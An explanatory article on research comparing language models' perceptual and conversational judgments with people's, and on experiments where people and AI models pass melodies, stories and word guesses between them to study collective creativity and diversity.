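The pitch and consonant ratings were new, so the models could not have memorised them. The other four sets came from earlier publications, so memorisation is harder to rule out for those. The models might also have used tables that convert frequencies into notes. To test this, the researchers shifted each frequency by a tenth of a semitone so that it no longer matched any note. GPT-4's correlation rose slightly, to .95.

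The models' pitch ratings also peaked at the octave, as Western listeners' ratings do, and multidimensional scaling turned GPT-3's ratings into a spiral with one turn per octave. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it correctly mentioned octaves for 10 of the 13 pairs with a 2:1 ratio. Text is a likely source of this pattern, since plenty of written music theory describes octaves. The human raters were Americans recruited online, and the models might have been worse at predicting ratings from the Tsimane', who did not match octaves when they sang.

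GPT-4's correlation with people exceeded the average of the two other models by .15 for colour, .16 for both pitch and taste, and .14 for consonants. The researchers had expected that GPT-4's training on images might help most with colour, so the similar gains suggest that better training on text was responsible. In a further test, they gave GPT-4 different kinds of information about the colours. Its correlation with people was .84 with colour codes, .79 with colour names, .77 with pictures of the colours, and .53 with only lists of words that people associate with each colour. The picture condition was at some disadvantage because the model saw no examples and rated each pair only once.

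### Blue in English and Russian

Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*sinij*) and light blue (*goluboj*). To test whether the models' answers depend on the language of the question, Marjieh and colleagues had them name 330 colours from a list of 15 names, first in English and then in Russian. They gave the same task to 103 British and 51 Russian speakers.

GPT-4 was the most similar to people in both languages. On an index where 1 means identical colour groupings and 0 means chance agreement, it scored .59 in English and .54 in Russian. Two groups of English speakers, one online and one in a laboratory, scored .73 against each other. GPT-4 separated the two Russian blues, but it used *goluboj* for 33 colours and *sinij* for 18, while people used them for 26 and 29. In English, it called 46 colours turquoise, three times as many as people did. It also named colours less well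 when the researchers used coordinates other than six-character colour codes, probably because those codes are so common on web pages.

In 2023 the authors took the result as support for the idea that language can reshape perception. By 2024 they were more cautious, writing that language may change the representation itself, or that Russian and English may simply attach different names to the same one. The naming task cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

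### Later models

Those results cover models from 2020 to 2023, and later research has tested newer models and harder material. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), Sanders, Dickson and colleagues had models that accept images rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They then checked whether the dimensions behind the ratings matched those that people use. For GPT-4o, the match was .93 for lightness and .91 for shininess, but only .32 for hue from red to green. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached .75 for hue. GPT-4o reached .80 when the analysis allowed ten dimensions instead of eight, so its ratings contained the hue information, but spread over more dimensions.

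The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 were also better than a map made from human similarity ratings at predicting how people sort rocks into categories. The human map was noisy because most pairs had only one or two ratings, which helps explain the result.

Other researchers have looked for human-like structure inside language models. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) compared the human data on colour, pitch and taste with the activity in each layer of four small open models. The colour wheel was clearest in the early-middle layers and faded later, while the structure for taste was the least stable. Human-like structure is therefore present in the models' processing as well as in their answers, but Singh and Chopra caution that similar geometry is not evidence of human-like perception. *Words That Make Language Models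 Perceive* (2025) reports that sensory prompts brought the representations of text-only models closer to those of models trained on sensory data.

Similarity ratings can also expose representations that are unlike ours. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), three of Jacoby's co-authors, working without him, applied the method to the numbers from 0 to 999. Six models rated similarity partly by size and partly by digits. For example, 331 is closer to 357 in size but closer to 231 as a string, because only one digit differs. Size alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and size and digits together explained 73 per cent. Telling the models to treat the digits as integers reduced the influence of the strings but did not remove it, and that influence led to wrong answers in a realistic task about chemical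 concentrations.

### Tone in conversation

*Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs* (Huang, van Rijn and colleagues, 2024, with Jacoby as last author) examines conversational tone, which has no physical measurement, unlike colours or musical tones. Studies of tone usually start from a ready-made list of tones and a chosen set of sentences, and both choices can bias the result, so the researchers had participants produce both. One person read a sentence and named its tone, perhaps "grateful". Another saw only that word and wrote a sentence in that tone, a third named the tone of the new sentence, and so on for 100 steps. This is again a form of Gibbs sampling, with tone and sentence as the two variables. The researchers ran 90 chains with people and did the same with GPT-4.

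GPT-4's tones were far less varied than those people gave. It named "excited" for 25 per cent of its sentences, while the most common human answer, "grateful", accounted for 4 per cent. The human answers were as varied as a set of about 45 equally common tones, and GPT-4's were as varied as a set of about 9 (5.48 and 3.10 bits of entropy).

To compare what the tones meant to people and to GPT-4, the researchers combined the most frequent tones from both into a list of 40 and picked 80 sentences, half from each. People and GPT-4 then rated how well every tone fitted every sentence. Their ratings correlated at .89 for "joyful", .46 for "apologetic" and .30 for "proud", which GPT-4 treated as a more neutral word than people did. The relations among the tones were more alike, with a correlation of .81. But both mainly divided the tones into pleasant and unpleasant, and a model that captured only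 this division would match a good part of the human pattern.

The project's 1,339 participants were all in the UK. Huang and colleagues tested only the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and did not vary its prompt or its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. A higher temperature might have produced more varied tones. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), a later study of sarcasm, slang and other figurative language, also found an uneven match. Models matched people's ratings of sentences fairly well but were less successful with the relations between the sentences.

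### Representational alignment

All these comparisons measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same things in the same way. Several fields use the term, and *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2023), by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, tries to give them a common vocabulary. It argues that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often duplicate one another's efforts because they describe the same problems differently. Jacoby is one of its 33 authors, along with Griffiths and Marjieh, but he did not lead the work.

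The paper sorts the research by three aims. Some studies measure alignment, and its example from cognitive science is Jacoby and McDermott's 2017 comparison of rhythm priors. Others bridge two systems by translating their representations into a shared space, as Huang and colleagues did when they put human and GPT-4 tones on one map. A third group tries to increase alignment by changing one of the systems, such as by training a vision model to agree with human similarity judgments. More alignment does not always make a model better. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite vision models that recognise objects well but match human judgments poorly, and a study in which highly aligned and highly misaligned models both learned from few examples more easily than moderately aligned ones.

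Jacoby sets out his view on using models to study people in the six-senses paper, whose preprint credits him and Griffiths with equal contributions. He and his co-authors argue that language models can inform cognitive science because their answers set a lower limit on how much about perception can be learned from language. But they write that researchers "should always benchmark them against genuine human data", because models can inherit biases from their training text.

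The paper names two other limits. It compares averages, so it cannot show whether a model captures differences between individuals. Its naming task also covers only two languages, both well represented online. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extended colour naming to nine languages besides English and found that the number of colour terms the models shared varied between languages, probably because of unequal training data.

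*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the question about individuals. It assembled experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability various models gave to each person's actual responses. Griffiths was a co-author, but Jacoby was not. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to its predictions. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, made the predictions slightly worse (*d* = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions). In the Qwen family, this effect grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations, although the underlying text predictors kept improving.

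That result does not settle whether assistants also have less human-like representations. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study of similarity between words, models trained to follow instructions generally had internal representations closer to human judgments than those of the text predictors they came from. Further training also doesn't have to make a model less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. It predicted people's responses better than its starting model did, even in tasks that were new to it (*d* = 0.28).

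## What has he found about culture passed between people and AI?

In his rhythm experiments, Jacoby used serial reproduction to find out what a listener expects. A chain of copies can also model culture on a small scale, because songs and stories change as people pass them on. *Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution* (2023), by Anglada-Tort, Harrison, Harin Lee and Jacoby, applies this approach to melody.

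### Melodies sung from person to person

The first singer in a chain hears a few random tones and sings them back. Software measures the pitch of each sung note, makes a new melody from these pitches and plays it to the next singer, shifted to suit that person's voice. In 12 online experiments, the team followed 3,424 melodies sung by 1,797 people in the United States and India.

In the simplest experiment, 188 Americans sang three-tone melodies in 590 chains, each ten copies long. The starting tones could have any pitch, but later melodies clustered near the whole semitones of Western music. A common result went up by a fifth (seven semitones) and back down. Intervals wider than seven semitones fell from 36 to 12 per cent of all intervals. Copying errors also shrank along the chains, so the melodies had become easier to sing back. In other experiments, five-tone melodies started with a level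 contour on average and developed an arch shape, and melodies that could change length became shorter.

Small intervals, small sets of pitches and arch shapes are common in songs around the world, and in this experiment copying alone produced them from random notes. Anglada-Tort and colleagues traced the changes to the limits of the voice and working memory, and to the music people already know. Singers who grew up with semitones and arches may have been restoring what was familiar, which complicates the result.

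The team also compared chains that passed between people with chains in which one person kept copying their own singing. The solitary chains changed slowly and ended in different places, while the shared ones changed fast and became alike. This could happen if, for example, half of all singers expect a leap of 4 semitones, half expect 8, and each copy moves halfway to what the singer expects. A solitary chain then ends at 4 or 8. A chain that passes through many singers in random order never settles, and in the long run its leap is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 8. Few of the shared chains are at either extreme, so they differ less from one another.

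### Stories in a network

A singer in a chain has to copy whatever they hear, but in everyday life people also choose what to copy. To study that choice, Jacoby and his colleagues moved from chains to networks, in which each participant sees work by several neighbours and picks one piece to build on. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) compares such networks made up of people, AI models or both.

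Each network was a five-by-five grid and ran for 25 rounds. It started from a short story about a man named John, who can't find his key and slumps against his front door, then hears his cat playing with the key inside. In every round, a new participant at each place in the grid chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. One condition used only people, one used only OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one mixed them. The human participants were 879 people in the UK, none of whom took part twice or knew whether a story came from a person or a model.

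Each condition seems to have been a single network, because 25 places and 25 rounds make 625 stories, which is also the number of people in the human-only condition. With only one network per condition, it is hard to know how much the results would vary if the experiment were run again. People made 254 of the contributions in the hybrid network, or about 41 per cent, although the paper describes an equal split between people and AI.

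A separate group of 94 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. The AI-only stories averaged 3.57, the human-only ones 2.48 and the hybrid ones 2.33. Ratings rose over time in the AI-only and hybrid networks but not in the human-only one. The researchers measured diversity by how little the words in each pair of stories overlapped, giving more weight to words that were rare in the collection.

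On this measure, the AI-only network started highest and fell by 0.03 over the experiment. The hybrid network started near the human-only one, rose by 0.10 and finished highest. Averaged over all 25 rounds, the AI-only network scored highest (0.88, against 0.86 for the hybrid and 0.82 for the human-only network).

People kept John, the cat and the keys in their stories until the end. GPT-4o soon dropped them, but its stories came to share a different theme, with words such as "celestial" and "dreams". Shiiku and colleagues think the hybrid network became more diverse because people preserved parts of the stories while the model introduced new ones. The singing arithmetic shows a similar effect. If every member of a group expects 4, all its chains end at 4, but adding members who expect 8 spreads them between 4 and 8.

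The team later enlarged the study to 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* again reports a marked fall in diversity in AI-only networks and the highest diversity in hybrid ones. It also describes the hybrid networks as highly creative, whereas their stories had the lowest average rating in the first version. People wrote more diverse stories in hybrid networks than in human-only ones. *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, a 2026 conference abstract by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, adds that these people also became more creative. Networks that combined GPT and Claude models had part of the same advantage, which suggests that some of it comes from mixing different kinds of contributor, whether or not any are human.

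### Guessing a hidden word

Ratings of stories depend on taste, so Jacoby's Cornell group also tried a task with a known answer. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, had players look for a hidden word such as "compass" or "lantern". A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and whoever played a round first saw the best guess from the round before. The score for a guess was

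score = 201.69 × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the guess and the hidden word in Word2Vec, a program that represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar contexts. The correct word scores 201.69, but players did not know this, so they had a reason to keep searching.

Hybrid groups, in which each round went at random to a person or to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did best. The researchers recorded the best score so far at each round and averaged it over all rounds and games. The average was 87.76 for hybrid groups and 65.25 for AI-only groups, equivalent to cosines of 0.44 and 0.32. Human-only games came in between, and people did better in groups with a new player each round than when one person played all ten rounds. Those human groups caught up with the hybrids in the last two rounds, so adding AI made the search faster but did not clearly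 improve the final result.

The order was different for diversity, measured as the share of distinct words among a game's guesses. This share was 0.86 for people playing alone, 0.58 for hybrid groups and 0.37 for Gemini. The groups with changing human players were also more diverse than the hybrid groups.

Li and colleagues attribute the results to a difference in how people and models search. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, sort the rounds by strategy. People tended to try unrelated words when the hint had a low score, but searched close to it when the score was high. Gemini stayed close to the hint in 99 per cent of rounds, however poor the hint was. If the best guess so far for "compass" was a musical instrument, Gemini might go on naming instruments. In a hybrid group, a person could move the search elsewhere and the model could then explore the new area thoroughly.

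The gains within hybrid groups fit this account. Gemini scored much higher in them than alone (*d* = 0.62). People tried more varied words in hybrid groups, but their scores barely differed from those in human-only groups (*d* = 0.03). Making the model's output more random did not help, nor did giving it the full history of guesses. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the average to 72.83, still well below the hybrid score. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. A model that abandoned poor hints would remove much of the advantage they found.

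### Where should the person go?

In October 2026 the group returned to stories, asking which job a person should do if AI does all the others. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), with Jacoby as last author, divided writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each step went to a different person or to a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo. The 333 participants contributed to 427 stories, counting drafts and revisions separately.

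AI-only chains again received higher creativity ratings than human-only ones (5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale), but this time the human stories were far more diverse (0.53 against 0.19). The researchers used a model to label the changes, and 44 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's were paraphrases. People more often removed parts of the plot or gave them a new role.

When people filled only one role and AI filled the rest, the diversity of the final stories was 0.40 if people revised, 0.36 if they planned, 0.28 if they drafted and 0.21 if they reviewed. Human plans and human drafts led to about equally diverse first versions, but more of the variety from plans remained after AI revision, because a plan fixes what happens in a story and the model mostly changed the wording. Human reviewers had little effect because the model's revisions seldom reflected their advice.

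The best role depends on what one wants. The researchers scored each arrangement as

*U* = *uZ*(diversity) + (1 − *u*)*Z*(creativity)

where each *Z* puts a measure on a common scale and *u* is the weight on diversity. Reviewing came out best when *u* was below 0.20, planning between 0.20 and 0.50, and revising above that. These boundaries are rough, because there were only about 24 chains per condition and the four roles did not differ significantly in creativity. People enjoyed reviewing less than writing the draft.

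Jacoby and several of the same colleagues have also studied programming in this way. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes coding chains in which an AI model could choose between versions in a person's place without making the results worse, as long as a person still wrote the instructions.

### Does AI make ideas more alike?

Many studies have found that AI help makes people's work more similar. Youngblood and colleagues describe one in which people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Of the ideas produced with ChatGPT, 94 per cent had overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". People without AI all came up with different ideas.

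To find where in the work this happens, Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors. Some had no help, some received both a metaphor and an explanation of it from AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and received only the explanation from AI. The figures below measure how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of the others, so a higher number means less diversity.

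| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

When AI supplied metaphors, both groups used a narrower range of them, with no detectable difference between the groups. When AI helped with explanations, the explanations became more alike but the metaphors hardly changed. Independent raters scored the AI-supplied metaphors higher, so individual writers have a reason to accept help that reduces variety overall.

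Dong and Yakura also had three models imitate the participants, using descriptions of their real backgrounds. Every simulated set of metaphors was less diverse than every human set. Raising the temperature increased diversity only up to a point, and the one setting that went further made about one word in seven gibberish.

In a review, Youngblood and colleagues, who include Anglada-Tort but not Jacoby, argue that such studies and the hybrid experiments measure different things. They compare asking many people to work separately with the same model to drawing many samples from one source. When people and models build on each other's work, the result depends on who is in the group and how they are connected. But the main evidence in the review for higher diversity in hybrid groups comes from Jacoby's story networks and word game, so the review is not an independent check on his findings.

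Creative work can also converge when people pass it on to one another. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026), another study without Jacoby, analysed 130,882 images from Artbreeder, a site where users remix one another's AI-generated pictures. During a contest, the images became simpler and converged on themes such as steampunk and alien architecture. Unusual images received more likes but fewer remixes. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot separate the influence of users' habits from that of the model.

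Among these experiments, only the story networks made hybrid groups more diverse than human-only groups, so the disagreement is also narrower than it first seems. In the word game, hybrid groups were more diverse than AI-only groups but less diverse than human-only ones. Hybrid groups also fell between the two in the October stories, except that chains with human reviewers were no more diverse than AI-only chains.

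Two features of that task probably contributed. First, every story in the network descended from the one about John's key, so people made their stories alike by staying close to their source. In the October study each chain began with its own plan, so staying close to the source would have kept the plots different. Second, the 2025 version measured diversity by comparing words, so two stories with the same plot in different words could count as diverse, while the October study compared meanings. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that AI makes wording more varied and ideas more uniform. They tested this hypothesis on the application essays of 372,793 college applicants. A study that started each place in a network with a different story and measured both words and meanings would help show which feature matters more.

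### The grants behind this work

Experiments like these need software that can recruit hundreds of people, place them in a network and call AI models at the right moment. Li and colleagues acknowledge two US National Science Foundation (NSF) grants for the word-guessing study, one of which is for building such software. According to NSF's *Infrastructure to Study Human-AI Hybrid Interactions with Behavioral Experiments*, the project will let thousands of people and bots interact in online experiments. Its tools will become part of PsyNet, the platform Jacoby's group already uses, and Dallinger, another platform for behavioural research. The project also includes three case studies of people and AI in groups, and training materials for other researchers. Princeton's share, under Tom Griffiths, is $400,000 from September 2025 to August 2028.

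The other grant, which partly supported the study, is for designing "smart environments to augment collective learning & creativity".
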